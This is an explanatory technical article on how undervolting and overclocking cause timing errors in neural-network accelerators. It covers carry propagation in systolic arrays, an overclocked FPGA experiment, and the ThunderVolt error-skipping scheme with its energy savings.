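# Timing errors in deep learning accelerators under reduced voltage and overclocking

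## How low voltage or a fast clock makes a chip compute wrong results

A deep learning accelerator is a chip that performs the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in neural networks. Like nearly every digital chip, it works in step with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks hundreds of millions or billions of times a second. At each tick, small storage elements called registers capture the values at their inputs, and the logic between the registers has until the next tick to produce new values. A timing error occurs when the logic does not finish in time. The register captures a value that has not settled, and the chip continues computing with a wrong number, usually without any error message.

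Undervolting, which means running a chip below its rated supply voltage, makes timing errors more likely because it slows the transistors. Overclocking, which means running the clock above its rated frequency, does so by giving them less time to switch. People undervolt to save electricity and overclock to gain speed. An attacker can also force timing errors on somebody else's chip, and a worn or badly made chip may produce them at its ordinary settings. Neural networks are unusual in that they often give the right answer even when some of their arithmetic is slightly off, and designers have long hoped to exploit this tolerance. How much they can exploit it depends on which numbers go wrong and by how much, which is determined by the circuits. The physics is the same in purpose-made accelerators, GPUs and FPGAs (chips whose logic the user can rewire after manufacture).

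### From a network layer to a grid of multipliers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it and computes each output as a weighted sum of them. If the activations are 4, 5 and 1, and the weights for one output are 2, −1 and 3, that output is 8 − 5 + 3 = 6. The layer then adds a constant and applies a simple function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If $W$ is the matrix of a layer's weights and $A$ is the matrix of a batch of inputs, nearly all the computation is the matrix product $WA$.

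The sum above repeats one step three times, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, called the partial sum. A multiply-accumulate unit, or MAC unit, is a circuit that does this step once per clock cycle. *ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018) simulated an accelerator modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with 8-bit weights and activations and 24-bit partial sums. The partial sums need the extra width because the product of two signed 8-bit numbers can reach 16,384, and 256 such products can add up to about 4.2 million, which takes 24 bits including the sign.

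Their accelerator has 65,536 MAC units in a systolic array, a 256 × 256 grid in which each unit exchanges data only with its neighbours. Each unit first receives one weight and keeps it. Activations then enter from the left, one per row per clock cycle, and move one unit to the right each cycle. Each row starts one cycle after the row above. Partial sums move down. In the first cycle, the top-left unit multiplies its weight by the first activation. In the second, the unit below it computes its own product and adds the partial sum from above. After 256 cycles, a finished sum leaves the bottom of the first column, and the second column's first sum follows one cycle later. For a grid of side $N$ and a batch of $B$ inputs, the whole multiplication takes $2N + B$ cycles, or 768 for a batch of 256 on this grid.

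This saves energy because the array reads each weight from memory once for the whole batch and each activation once for all the columns. It also lets errors propagate. A wrong partial sum passes to the next unit down, which adds a correct product to it and passes the result on, until it reaches the bottom of the array. A plain array does not check partial sums along the way.

Hardware of this general kind is in everyday use. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that ranks content for billions of users and has 64 processing elements, each containing two blocks of MAC units. Other designs keep the partial sums in place and move the weights and activations past them, but the MAC step is the same.

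### The timing condition

For a register to capture the right value, the signal has to leave the previous register, cross the logic in between and arrive slightly before the tick. Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, a study of voltage attacks on FPGAs, write the condition as

$$t_{clk} \ge t_{c2q} + t_{comb} + t_{setup} + t_{skew}$$

Here $t_{clk}$ is the clock period. The register delay $t_{c2q}$ is the time a register takes to output its new value after a clock tick, and $t_{comb}$ is the time the signal needs to cross the critical path, the slowest route through the logic. The setup time $t_{setup}$ is how long the value must be steady before the next tick. The last term, clock skew, accounts for the tick reaching different parts of the chip at slightly different times.

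In an invented example, a chip runs at 1 GHz, so its clock period is 1 ns. The register delay is 0.05 ns, the logic delay 0.80 ns, the setup time 0.04 ns and the skew 0.03 ns. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 0.92 ns, and the circuit works with 0.08 ns of slack. Raising the clock to 1.1 GHz cuts the period to 0.91 ns, just below what the path needs. Keeping the clock at 1 GHz but lowering the voltage until everything except the skew takes 15% longer causes the same kind of timing violation, because the right-hand side grows to about 1.05 ns.

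The reason to lower the voltage at all is the square in the formula for dynamic power, the power a chip spends on switching. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give it together with the usual approximation for the delay of a logic gate:

$$P_{dyn} \propto V^2 f, \qquad t_d \propto \frac{V}{(V - V_{th})^{\alpha}}$$

$V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. $V_{th}$ is the threshold voltage, roughly the point at which a transistor switches on, and $\alpha$ is a property of the transistors that typically lies between 1 and 2. (Total power also includes leakage, which flows whether or not anything switches and which falls with voltage too, though more slowly.) With $V_{th}$ = 0.35 V and $\alpha$ = 1.3, values chosen for illustration, the two formulas give the following at a constant clock:

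| Supply voltage | Dynamic power | Gate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 V | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 V | 79% | 115% |
| 0.7 V | 60% | 140% |
| 0.6 V | 44% | 186% |
| 0.5 V | 31% | 301% |

Lowering the voltage by the first tenth of a volt cuts dynamic power by 21% and increases delay by 15%. The trade-off worsens at lower voltages because delay rises steeply as $V - V_{th}$ approaches zero. *Challenges and Opportunities in Near-Threshold DNN Accelerators around Timing Errors* (2020) reports simulations in which the delay of basic gates near the threshold voltage is more than ten times its usual value.

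A chip can run safely at a lower voltage if its clock slows enough. Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), a software control that most processors have, therefore adjusts the two together. In *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) laid out a 32 × 32 systolic array in a 2-nanometre process and found that its highest safe clock fell from 2.1 GHz at 0.7 V to 1.3 GHz at 0.5 V and 0.6 GHz at 0.4 V, before any allowance for manufacturing differences. Getting the low power at the original speed means letting the timing condition fail some of the time.

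### The guardband

Manufacturers guarantee a chip at a nominal voltage, which they set higher than most chips need on most days. The gap between the nominal voltage and the lowest voltage at which a given chip still computes correctly is called the guardband.

The margin allows for process variation, the small manufacturing differences that leave some transistors slower than others. It also allows for temperature, which changes how fast transistors switch, and for ageing, which shifts their threshold voltages over years of use. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% extra delay for ageing and 5% for random variation as the conventional allowance. Designers who cover ageing with extra voltage usually plan for about ten years of wear, according to *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025), so the chip uses more power than it needs for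 most of its life.

Voltage droop can also cause timing errors. The wiring that feeds a chip has resistance and inductance. A large steady current lowers the voltage at the far end through the resistance, and a sudden change in current, such as when thousands of MAC units start at once, causes a further brief dip through the inductance. Every gate in the affected region slows down during the dip, and even a very short dip can cause an error if it makes one signal late for one clock tick. Designers usually protect against this by keeping the supply voltage higher at all times, which uses extra energy even when no droop is coming (*ReVolt*, 2026). The more they trim this margin to save energy, the more droops limit the clock. In *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits*, Srinivas, Jones and colleagues (2026) try to ease this conflict with a circuit that adapts the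 clock within moments of a dip.

*Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020), a survey of voltage margins, reports that those for GPUs consist of about 0.07 V for process variation, 0.02 V for temperature and 0.1 V for voltage noise (droops and similar disturbances). More than half of the margin therefore covers events that are mostly absent.

Lowering the voltage within the guardband reduces slack but causes no errors, because the registers capture the same bits as long as every path meets the timing condition. In one example from the survey, three chips of the same ARM server processor model had a nominal voltage of 0.98 V. The lowest voltage at which the most robust core of each chip ran all ten test programs correctly was 0.885 V for two chips and 0.900 V for the third. This saved 18.4% and 15.7% of the power, respectively, as the $V^2$ rule predicts.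 A manufacturer that sells all three under one specification has to set the voltage high enough for the third chip, and also allow for heat and aging. The average guardband in the survey ranges from 12% of the nominal voltage for processors to 39% for FPGAs. An operator can instead use this margin to raise the clock frequency, and Coburn and colleagues list safe overclocking among the tasks of bringing Meta's chip into production.

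The behavior just below the guardband is less settled. Delay depends on the data, because different numbers send signals down different paths, and most operations finish early. *Challenges and Opportunities* tested all 16.8 million combinations of an 8-bit weight with a change from one 8-bit activation to another. More than 95% of them took between 20% and 60% of the multiplier's worst-case time, and only about 3% took longer. This suggests that a slightly undervolted MAC unit should rarely fail. Some designs rely on this, for instance by using Razor flip-flops, which sample a signal a second time to catch late arrivals. Omidi and colleagues likewise model a steep but continuous increase in faults, with the probability of a fault growing exponentially as the margin disappears.

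*Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of hardware that tolerates errors, reports by contrast that many ordinary circuits fail catastrophically close to the nominal voltage, because their designers have already trimmed the slack from every path. Maras and colleagues also argue that the worst case should not be treated as rare in a systolic array. The units are all alike and all busy, so a carry path that has become too slow will keep causing errors. Much of this disagreement is probably about scale, since an input sequence that is rare for one MAC unit has 65,536 chances to occur in every cycle of a large array.

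### Why the largest bits tend to go wrong first

The effect of a late signal depends on which bit it carries. A simple binary adder has a small circuit for each bit position and works like addition on paper, going from right to left and passing a carry to the next position whenever one overflows. The leftmost bit is therefore the last to be certain.

When a 24-bit accumulator, the part of the MAC unit that holds and updates the partial sum, adds −3 and 5, a carry has to travel through most of its bits. In the standard notation for signed numbers, −3 is twenty-two ones followed by 01, and 5 is twenty-one zeros followed by 101. In the lowest position, 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry. The second position has two 0s, so the carry makes it 1 and goes no further. The third position has 1 + 1 again, which gives 0 and a new carry. Every higher position adds a 1 and a 0, so it shows 1 until the carry arrives,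 then changes to 0 and passes the carry on. These twenty-one positions must change in turn before the register can capture the correct answer, 2. If the clock ticks when the carry still has four positions to go, those four stay at 1 and the register stores −1,048,574.

*Machine Learning Attack and Defense on Voltage Over-scaling-based Lightweight Authentication* (2018) gives an example of a timing error in an adder. The carry from one stage takes 11 units of time, but the clock period is 10, so the next stage still has the old 0 at its input when the clock ticks, and a sum that should be 2 comes out as 0. Whether a late carry causes an error depends on the previous inputs as well as the current ones, because the leftover value sometimes happens to be correct.

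Commercial designs use faster adders that work out carries for groups of bits in parallel. This shortens the wait, but a high bit still depends on every bit below it. The stored bit is not always the old one, because a bit may flip between 0 and 1 while carries pass through, and the clock tick can catch it in either state. Maras and colleagues simulated 4-bit and 8-bit inputs and found that they corrupted the 24-bit accumulator about equally often, which they attributed to these temporary flips.

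In the same simulations, with identical transistors, timing errors at 0.5 V fell almost entirely in the top seven of the 24 bits. With realistic variation in the threshold voltage, they began as low as the twelfth bit. All 24 bits were safe at a clock of 1.0 GHz, but only the lowest 19 were safe at 1.4 GHz and the lowest 11 at 2.0 GHz. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found the same concentration in the high bits of a simulated 22-nanometre array. *GAVINA* (Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues, 2025) also found it at 12 nanometres, and adds that one wrong bit makes errors in its neighbours more likely. The evidence for multipliers is thinner. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) reports that higher output bits of an 8-bit multiplier are more sensitive, but it examined only the lowest five of the sixteen.

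Reordering the additions provides a more telling test. Each time a partial sum crosses zero, it can cause a long carry, as in the example above. Li and colleagues sorted the inputs of two image classifiers so that the mostly positive weights came first, which reduces the number of sign changes in the partial sums without changing the final sums. The timing error rate fell by a factor of 4.9 on average, and by a factor of 7.8 when they also grouped outputs with similar patterns of signs. These reductions would be hard to explain unless long carries were causing most of the errors.

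The description above applies to integer adders. Omidi and colleagues found that most bit flips in the floating-point arithmetic of an undervolted GPU occurred in low-significance bits, where they do little harm.

The size of the error from a flipped bit in a partial sum depends almost entirely on the bit's position. If a 24-bit running total is 1,000, flipping the lowest bit makes it 1,001, a change too small to affect a classifier's result. Flipping bit 20, counting from zero, makes it 1,049,576, and flipping the top bit, which carries the sign, makes it about −8.4 million. Later steps in the network reduce some of these errors. ReLU turns the large negative number into zero. Accelerators also commonly convert each finished sum back to 8 bits for the next layer, which caps very large values at the top of the 8-bit range. Beyond some point, as Li and colleagues observed in language models,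 a flip in a still higher bit does no further damage. But a single flipped bit can still leave an output at its maximum when it should be close to zero, which is a serious error.

### Late logic, failing memory and lost control

Low voltage also causes errors in memory. A cell of on-chip memory (SRAM) holds its bit in a loop of transistors that keep one another in place. As the voltage falls, the loop can withstand less electrical noise, and at some point the bit flips. A slower clock gives a late adder time to finish, but it does not restore a lost bit, because the flip is not a timing error.

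*Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) reports this decline in the stacked memory that sits beside many accelerators, which uses a different type of cell. The memory had no faults from its nominal 1.2 V down to 0.98 V. Below that, the number of faults grew exponentially until every bit was affected at about 0.84 V. Below 0.81 V the memory stopped responding, and it needed a complete restart even after the voltage was restored.

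The two kinds of fault affect a neural network differently. A late partial sum corrupts one output once, while a flipped bit in a stored weight corrupts every calculation that uses the weight until the chip reloads it. Memory is much easier to protect, however. A word should come out of memory exactly as it went in, so a few check bits stored with it can be used to detect and correct a flip. A sum is a new number and has no check bits of its own. Xie and colleagues therefore leave memory faults to error-correcting codes and study only errors in calculation.

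Designers can also give memory a separate supply. Meta's first AI chip ran its logic at 0.67 V and its memories at 0.75 V. Maras and colleagues kept the memory at about 0.7 V while lowering the surrounding logic to 0.5 V or less.

Even within the logic, some errors are much worse than others. A late bit in a MAC unit gives a wrong number, while one in an address counter makes the chip fetch the wrong data. A late bit in the circuits that sequence the chip's operations can put it in a state it cannot leave, so it hangs. A neural network's tolerance for errors doesn't help then, because the chip produces no output. Fornt and colleagues therefore lowered the voltage of only the multiplying array and kept the control circuits and memories at voltages where they met their timing.

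A separate supply alone does not fully protect the circuits that are running safely. A register whose input changes right at the clock edge can become metastable, meaning its output stays between 0 and 1 for a while, and this metastability can spread into those circuits. Fornt and colleagues estimate that a single unprotected flip-flop in their process, clocked at 100 MHz with late inputs, would cause a failure about every microsecond. Adding two storage stages at the border between the voltage regions increases the estimated time between failures to more than 10⁷⁰ years. Omidi and colleagues used a tuning program to undervolt an off-the-shelf GPU, where they had no such border. They lowered the voltage step by step and set their minimum at the last setting where training still ran to the end.

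## Wrong outputs from a small overclocked multiplier array

Maras and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Fornt and colleagues all located the vulnerable bits by simulating circuits. Chamberlin, Gerber and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Timing Error Characteristics from Overclocked Systolic Multiply–Accumulate Arrays in FPGAs*, overclocked a physical chip and recorded its wrong outputs. They worked at Utah State University with a Zybo Z7-20, a development board whose main chip combines a two-core processor with an FPGA. On the FPGA they built a systolic array, a 2 × 2 grid of MAC units with 8-bit inputs, designed for a 125 MHz clock. They set the design software to build the multipliers from general-purpose logic instead of the FPGA's dedicated multiplier blocks.

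They then raised the clock from 125 to 450 MHz in steps of 5 MHz. The voltage stayed at its nominal value and the temperature within about 1.5 °C of 46 °C. Only the array ran fast. The processor stayed at its normal 667 MHz and exchanged numbers with the array through buffers. Since a timing error can also corrupt a circuit's internal state, the software reset the array between calculations. In the first experiment, the array performed the same multiplication 4,000 times at each frequency:

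$$\begin{pmatrix}7&11\\13&23\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&53\\17&19\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}222&580\\456&1126\end{pmatrix}$$

Every output was correct up to 310 MHz. At 315 MHz, two and a half times the design clock, one bit was wrong in the output that should have been 580. At 420 MHz, 12 to 14 of the 68 bits in the four outputs were wrong.

The design software had predicted errors at a much lower clock frequency. It calculated a limit of 135 MHz from the critical path, which ends at the top bit of an output, but the test inputs never exercise that path. Its limit for the slowest path to bit 7, the first bit to fail, was 168 MHz. Part of the remaining gap is guardband, because the software assumes the highest permitted temperature and the lowest permitted supply voltage, and the board ran cooler and at a higher voltage.

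### How few wrong values appeared

Each output has 17 bits, so it can take 131,071 wrong values. Chamberlin and colleagues counted how many different wrong values each output produced at each frequency. Errors occurred at 28 frequencies, which gives 112 combinations of frequency and output, and 88 of these combinations had at least one wrong value. Of those 88, 42 had exactly one and 32 had two. The highest count was seven, at 400 MHz, in the output that should be 1126. A value that appeared once in 4,000 runs counts as much as one that appeared every time, so a typical run may have been even more predictable.

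Comparing seven with 131,071 somewhat overstates the surprise, since nobody expects a late carry to spread results evenly over the whole range. The number of wrong bits is a better guide. At 420 MHz, every run had 12 to 14 wrong bits out of 68. If each bit had flipped independently with the same probability, averaging 13 flips per run, about one run in twenty would have had fewer than 7 or more than 19 wrong bits.

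Raising the clock frequency sometimes made a wrong output correct. The output that should be 580 was wrong at every frequency from 315 to 365 MHz, correct in all runs from 370 to 395 MHz, and wrong again from 400 MHz. The earlier clock tick probably sampled a bit that was still switching at a moment when it happened to have the correct value.

Chamberlin and colleagues next tried four other input patterns, with 110 runs at each frequency. All the examples they give use weights of 3 and 3 in the first row and 7 and 7 in the second. In the table, a slash separates the rows of each matrix.

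| Pattern | Activations | Correct product | First errors | Most wrong values for one output at any frequency | Bits that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 3, 3 / 7, 7 | 415 MHz | 1 | 3, 5 |
| Diagonal | 3, 0 / 0, 7 | 9, 9 / 49, 49 | 395 MHz | 2 | 3, 5 |
| Hamming | 1, 1 / 7, 7 | 10, 10 / 70, 70 | 390 MHz | 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Prime | 23, 23 / 31, 31 | 230, 230 / 310, 310 | 325 MHz | 3 | 3 to 8 |

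The identity pattern imitates the many zeros in neural network data, and the diagonal pattern separates the multipliers to show whether some are slower than others. The Hamming pattern is supposed to keep the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two values differ, at 2 for every pair of multiplied numbers, although the printed example multiplies 7 by 7, which have a distance of 0. Prime numbers should make it easier to trace a wrong product back to its factors.

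Larger numbers caused more activity in the multipliers and failed at much lower frequencies. At 400 MHz the identity pattern had no errors, the diagonal and Hamming patterns had one wrong bit, and the prime pattern had seven, so the error rate at that frequency depends on the pattern. With the prime pattern at 425 MHz, no output took more than three wrong values, but the four outputs together formed eight different wrong matrices.

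Higher bits generally failed at lower frequencies, as the simulations would suggest, though not in strict order. In the prime pattern, bit 7 failed first, at 325 MHz, followed by bits 8, 6, 4, 5 and 3. Bits 0 to 2 never failed in any of the four patterns, and neither did any bit above 8. The bits above 8 are at the end of the longest paths in the circuit, but none of the correct products exceeds 310, so these bits were unlikely to change from zero.

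### Why the same inputs fail in the same way

*Assessing The Impact of Timing Errors on HPC Applications* (Chang, Yin and Erez, 2019), a simulation study of arithmetic circuits, illustrates the mechanism with an example in which the previous output was 1111, the correct new output is 0010, and every bit except the lowest is late. The register therefore stores 1110, which combines the three old upper bits with the new lowest bit. Repeating both calculations in the same order, at the same clock speed and voltage, makes the same bits late and gives 1110 again.

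Conditions in the Utah State experiment were nearly ideal for such repetition. The reset gave the array much the same history before each calculation, and the steady voltage and temperature kept the delays nearly constant. The results could then vary by chance only when a signal arrived almost exactly at the clock tick.

The bit-by-bit results fit this account. Chamberlin and colleagues pooled the four outputs, so a bit that fails in one output on every run appears as a 25% error rate. Most of the nonzero rates they report are close to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which suggests that each bit of each output usually failed either always or never. For the Hamming pattern, the error rate of bit 6 was 0% at 385 MHz, 14% at 390 MHz and 25% at 395 MHz. If a single output was responsible, its bit 6 went from always right to always wrong while the clock period shrank by less than 0.07 ns. Between those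 two frequencies, tiny disturbances in the clock or the supply voltage probably determined whether the bit was correct on each run.

Whole outputs behaved in the same way. Neighbouring frequencies often produced the same wrong values until the clock reached a frequency where the results became unstable and new values appeared. For the prime pattern, this happened at 350, 365, 385 and 395 MHz. One frequency step higher, the results became stable again, often at a value that had first appeared at the unstable frequency.

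### The objection to random bit flips

Researchers studying how timing errors affect neural networks rarely have a failing chip to test, so many run the network in software and flip bits at random. Each bit has a fixed probability of flipping, regardless of the numbers being multiplied. Chamberlin and colleagues object that real timing errors are far from random. Chamberlin's earlier student poster, *Evaluating Timing Errors in A.I. Hardware Accelerators*, had already called them "discrete and deterministic". *LEVAX* (2019) adds that a uniform flip probability ignores both the different delays of the paths to different bits and the effect of the input data on which paths matter.

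Chang and colleagues measured how simplifying timing errors to single random bit flips affects results. They injected errors into six scientific programs, deriving each error from the simulated circuit and its actual inputs. More than 80% of these errors changed several bits at once, mostly low ones, because the high bits seldom differed from one result to the next. Flipping one random bit instead overestimated the share of runs that crashed or gave obviously bad output by at least 7 percentage points. It also overestimated the share with silent data corruption, by 5.7 points for a moderate voltage droop and 3.6 points for a deeper one.

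That direction may not hold for an accelerator. When a signed partial sum crosses zero, nearly all its high bits change at once, so any that don't update in time keep old values that are now wrong. None of the printed examples from Chamberlin's array include this case, because all their inputs are positive.

The objection also applies to some simulations more than others. *FATE* (2018) predicts timing errors from modelled circuit delays, although Chamberlin and colleagues list it among the studies that assume random errors. Its more accurate version came within 4.3% of the error rates from a full timing simulation and ran eight times as fast. Xie and colleagues use random flips but base the error pattern on a timing analysis of the circuit, which accounts for the unequal delays but not for most of the influence of the data.

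Researchers use simplified error models because detailed simulation is slow. Fornt and colleagues simulated every gate delay in their array, which multiplies 73,728 pairs of single bits in each cycle, and needed about two hours to process one small image with ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They replaced the simulation with a table of error probabilities. The probability for each bit depends on its position, the correct result, the previous result and whether the two bits above it are wrong. The table cut the time to 0.2 seconds per image, and its measure of error size stayed within 8% of the full simulation on average. The method still draws errors at random, so the same input can give different results on two runs, but unlike independent bit flips, these errors depend on the data.

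That remaining randomness may matter little for estimating average accuracy over thousands of images, because the finding of few wrong values applies to one fixed input, and a network constantly receives new inputs, each with its own wrong values. Repeatability matters more when the same calculation runs twice. A common way to catch a passing fault is to rerun the calculation on the same chip and compare the answers, but this would miss an error that comes out the same both times. Repeatable errors could also be easier to correct. Chamberlin and colleagues note that existing predictors usually forecast only that an error will occur, and they hope to forecast the wrong value itself. Chamberlin (2024), a master's thesis with almost the same title, proposes that such measurements could supplement simulated timing errors and sometimes replace them.

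### One board and four MAC units

All of these measurements come from a single board, and other boards may produce different errors. In *Error Analysis for the Support of Robust Voltage Scaling*, Roberts, Austin and colleagues (2005) undervolted the dedicated multipliers on three FPGAs and tested about 8.6 billion combinations of 17-bit inputs on each. Error rates differed between chips that ran the same design on the same inputs. Several bits often flipped together, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, and the researchers concluded that variation within and between chips made the exact flips unpredictable. This is compatible with Chamberlin's result, since an error can repeat exactly on one chip but differ on another. Correcting errors from a list of known wrong values would therefore probably require measuring each chip separately.

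Dedicated multipliers, which Chamberlin and colleagues disabled, may also produce less regular errors, at least when the voltage is unsteady. In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) subjected such multipliers to brief voltage glitches. The multipliers returned either the result for the previous input or a value with no obvious pattern. A purpose-made accelerator has different slow paths again. In Maras and colleagues' 2-nanometre array, they are in the adder that updates the partial sum.

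The array's small size is a more serious limit. Each output here is the sum of two products, while a column of a 256 × 256 array adds 256. If every MAC unit in the column repeated its errors exactly, the final sum would repeat as well. But with so many units, some are likely to be close to the point where chance determines their output, and each of those can change the total. In normal use, the preceding inputs also vary, as does the supply voltage when thousands of units switch together. Chamberlin and colleagues did not run a neural network, so their data do not show how such errors would affect a classifier's answers.

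No one seems to have published the same count of wrong values for a larger physical array. *SCISSORS* (2025) describes undervolted arrays of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 units on a chip from the same Zynq family, but it aims to detect errors of any kind. It builds a mathematical check on the matrix product into the array and adjusts the voltage as the chip runs. The check added an overhead of 11% to the smaller array and 8% to the larger one, and the lower voltage nearly doubled energy efficiency.

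## Skipping late results in a simulated data-centre accelerator (ThunderVolt)

Chamberlin and colleagues recorded late results in four MAC units. A data-centre accelerator can have tens of thousands, and its designers have to decide what the chip should do when one is late. ThunderVolt, which Zhang and colleagues at New York University proposed in 2018, gives the late unit extra time to finish and skips the next multiplication to stay on schedule. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, it was the first attempt to run an accelerator as large and parallel as Google's TPU at voltages that cause timing errors. Designers of later accelerators often compare their work with it.

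### Redoing the work or letting errors through

Before ThunderVolt, designers mostly either redid late work or let the wrong result through. Redoing it requires detecting late results, usually with a Razor flip-flop. An ordinary flip-flop stores one bit at each clock tick. A Razor flip-flop also samples the same wire a second time, half a clock period later in Zhang and colleagues' design, and keeps the second sample in a shadow storage element. If the two samples differ, the signal arrived after the tick, and the shadow element has the correct bit. Designers add buffers to slow the shortest paths, because a signal from the next operation could otherwise arrive before the second sample.

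An ordinary processor can repeat the affected instruction, at the cost of a few cycles now and then. In a large array, however, errors are no longer occasional. Suppose each MAC unit is late once in 100,000 operations, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 65,536 units is late in a given cycle is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{65{,}536} \approx 0.48$$

One late unit holds up the whole array because each activation has to arrive at the same time as the right partial sum. *Efficient Hardware for Deep Learning*, a later summary from the same laboratory, the EnSuRe group, explains that a unit repeating its work falls out of step with all the others. Stopping every unit in one cycle is impractical on a chip of this size. The late unit can instead pass a stall signal to its neighbours, which pass it on, but all 256 rows still have to skip a cycle once the signal reaches the left edge.

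These pauses use up the energy that the lower voltage saves. At 90% of the nominal voltage, a cycle takes about 0.9² = 81% of the usual dynamic energy. If the array repeated 48% of its cycles, and each repeat took as much energy as the first attempt, it would use 0.81 × 1.48, or 120%, of the original energy. Zhang and colleagues found that redoing work increased energy use at voltages below 90% of nominal, even with an ideal repair that took only one cycle. *Challenges and Opportunities* calculates that a timing error rate of 0.02% would cause about four errors per cycle in an array of this size, so the array would spend about half its time waiting.

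Letting errors through adds no delay, but it ruins the results. Zhang and colleagues ran a digit-recognition network at 85% of the nominal voltage, where only 0.01% of MAC operations were late. In the third layer, the root-mean-square error was 33.9 times the average correct value. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so a few huge errors dominate it. Each sum in that layer has 256 terms, so only about 2.5% of the sums should contain an error. A typical wrong sum must then have been off by roughly 200 times the average correct value, as expected if late carries were corrupting the high-order bits.

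*Challenges and Opportunities* reports a similar collapse in a simulation near the threshold voltage. Accuracy on the same digit task fell from 98% to 84% at a timing error rate of about 0.045%, and to 35% when the rate rose another 0.009 percentage points. Maras and colleagues found that a single failing MAC unit in their newer 2-nanometre design could reduce an image classifier's accuracy to 0%.

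### How TE-Drop works

TE-Drop, the central technique in ThunderVolt, gives a late operation extra time by taking it from the next unit down the column. Suppose the four units in a column compute the products −3, 5, 8 and 6, which add up to 16. The second operation, −3 + 5, is the earlier example in which a late carry left −1,048,574 in the register.

| Cycle | Product | Correct running sum | Error let through | TE-Drop |
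|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 (late) | 2 | −1,048,574 | −1,048,574, then 2 from the shadow element |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | −1,048,566 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | −1,048,560 | 8 |

At the end of cycle 2, the second unit's main register captures the wrong sum, and the third unit starts adding 8 to it. Halfway through cycle 3, the shadow element captures the correct value, 2. The two samples differ, which triggers an error signal to the third unit. A multiplexer in that unit, which selects one of two inputs, discards the unit's own result and passes on the 2. The fourth unit adds 6 as usual, and the column delivers its sum on time. Producing the error signal takes 16.7% of a clock period and passing the value through the multiplexer takes 2%, so both fit into the remaining half of the cycle.

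Zhang and colleagues write the result of a column of $N$ units as

$$y_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_{ik}\,a_{kj}\,e_{ij(k-1)}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ and $a_{kj}$ are the weight and activation that unit $k$ multiplies, and $e_{ijk}$ is 0 if that unit's operation is late and 1 if it is on time. Each product is multiplied by the $e$ of the unit above, except the first, which has no unit above it and so has a factor of 1. In the example, only the second operation is late, so the sum is −3 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 8 × 0 + 6 × 1 = 8.

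TE-Drop thus keeps the late product and drops the next one, although the EnSuRe group's summary describes it as dropping the faulty operation. Keeping the late product is probably better, because larger numbers tended to fail first in the overclocked FPGA array, so a late product may well contribute more to the sum than an average one.

The answer of 8 is still wrong, but by 8 instead of more than a million. A single skip cannot change the sum by more than 16,384, the largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers, whereas a wrong top bit changes it by 8.4 million. Most skips change the sum by far less than 16,384 because most weights in a neural network are small, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed for their own networks.

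At a timing error rate of 10%, a column of 256 units loses about 26 terms from each sum. If the terms are similar in size and equally often positive and negative, the losses partly cancel, and the typical error is about √0.1, or 32%, of the typical size of the sum. Despite errors this large, Zhang and colleagues found that networks could tolerate error rates above 10%. They compare TE-Drop with dropconnect, a training method that removes random connections so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The comparison is loose because timing errors depend on the data and may affect the same operations whenever the same inputs recur.

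### A separate voltage for each layer

The layers of a network process different values, so their timing error rates differ at the same voltage. At 65% of the nominal voltage, the worst layer's error rate was between 2 and 20 times the best layer's, depending on the network. In the two smaller networks, the later layers had the most errors, while in the two larger ones the error rate fell with depth. If the whole network ran at one voltage, the worst layer would limit the savings in all the others.

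ThunderVolt therefore changes the voltage from layer to layer. The designer sets a total error budget, $p_{total}$, for the $L$ layers together. An algorithm ranks the layers by their error rates at the lowest permitted voltage and starts with the layer that has the fewest errors. The target for the $i$-th layer in this order is an equal share of what remains:

$$p_{target} = \frac{p_{remain}}{L-i+1}$$

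The algorithm chooses the voltage that gives the highest error rate within this target. It then subtracts the layer's actual error rate from the remaining budget and moves on to the next layer.

For example, suppose the budget is 6% and three layers have error rates of 1%, 3% and 8% at the lowest voltage. The first layer's target is 2%, but its error rate is only 1% even at the lowest voltage, so it runs at that voltage and leaves 5% for the other two, or 2.5% each. If the algorithm had started with the worst layer, that layer and the middle one would have received 2% each, and 1% of the budget would have gone unused. Dividing the budget equally assumes that errors are equally harmful in every layer, which is a simplification.

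The algorithm needs an error profile for each layer. A designer can get this from simulations, or from a counting circuit on the finished chip that adds up the error signals from all the MAC units. The circuit increases the area by less than 10% and uses no extra power once the voltages are set. Each chip has to be measured separately because manufacturing differences give it a different profile.

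### Savings in simulation

Zhang and colleagues designed the full 256 × 256 array with a 45-nanometre library of logic gates and simulated their delays. They tested four networks. Three each have four fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The fourth is AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012.

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy with 8-bit numbers and no errors | Energy saved on test data |
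|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 98.15% | 56% |
| Reuters | Sorting texts by category | 91.32% | 56% |
| TIMIT | Recognising speech | 73.91% | 50% |
| ImageNet (AlexNet) | Classifying photographs | 76.33% | 36.3% |

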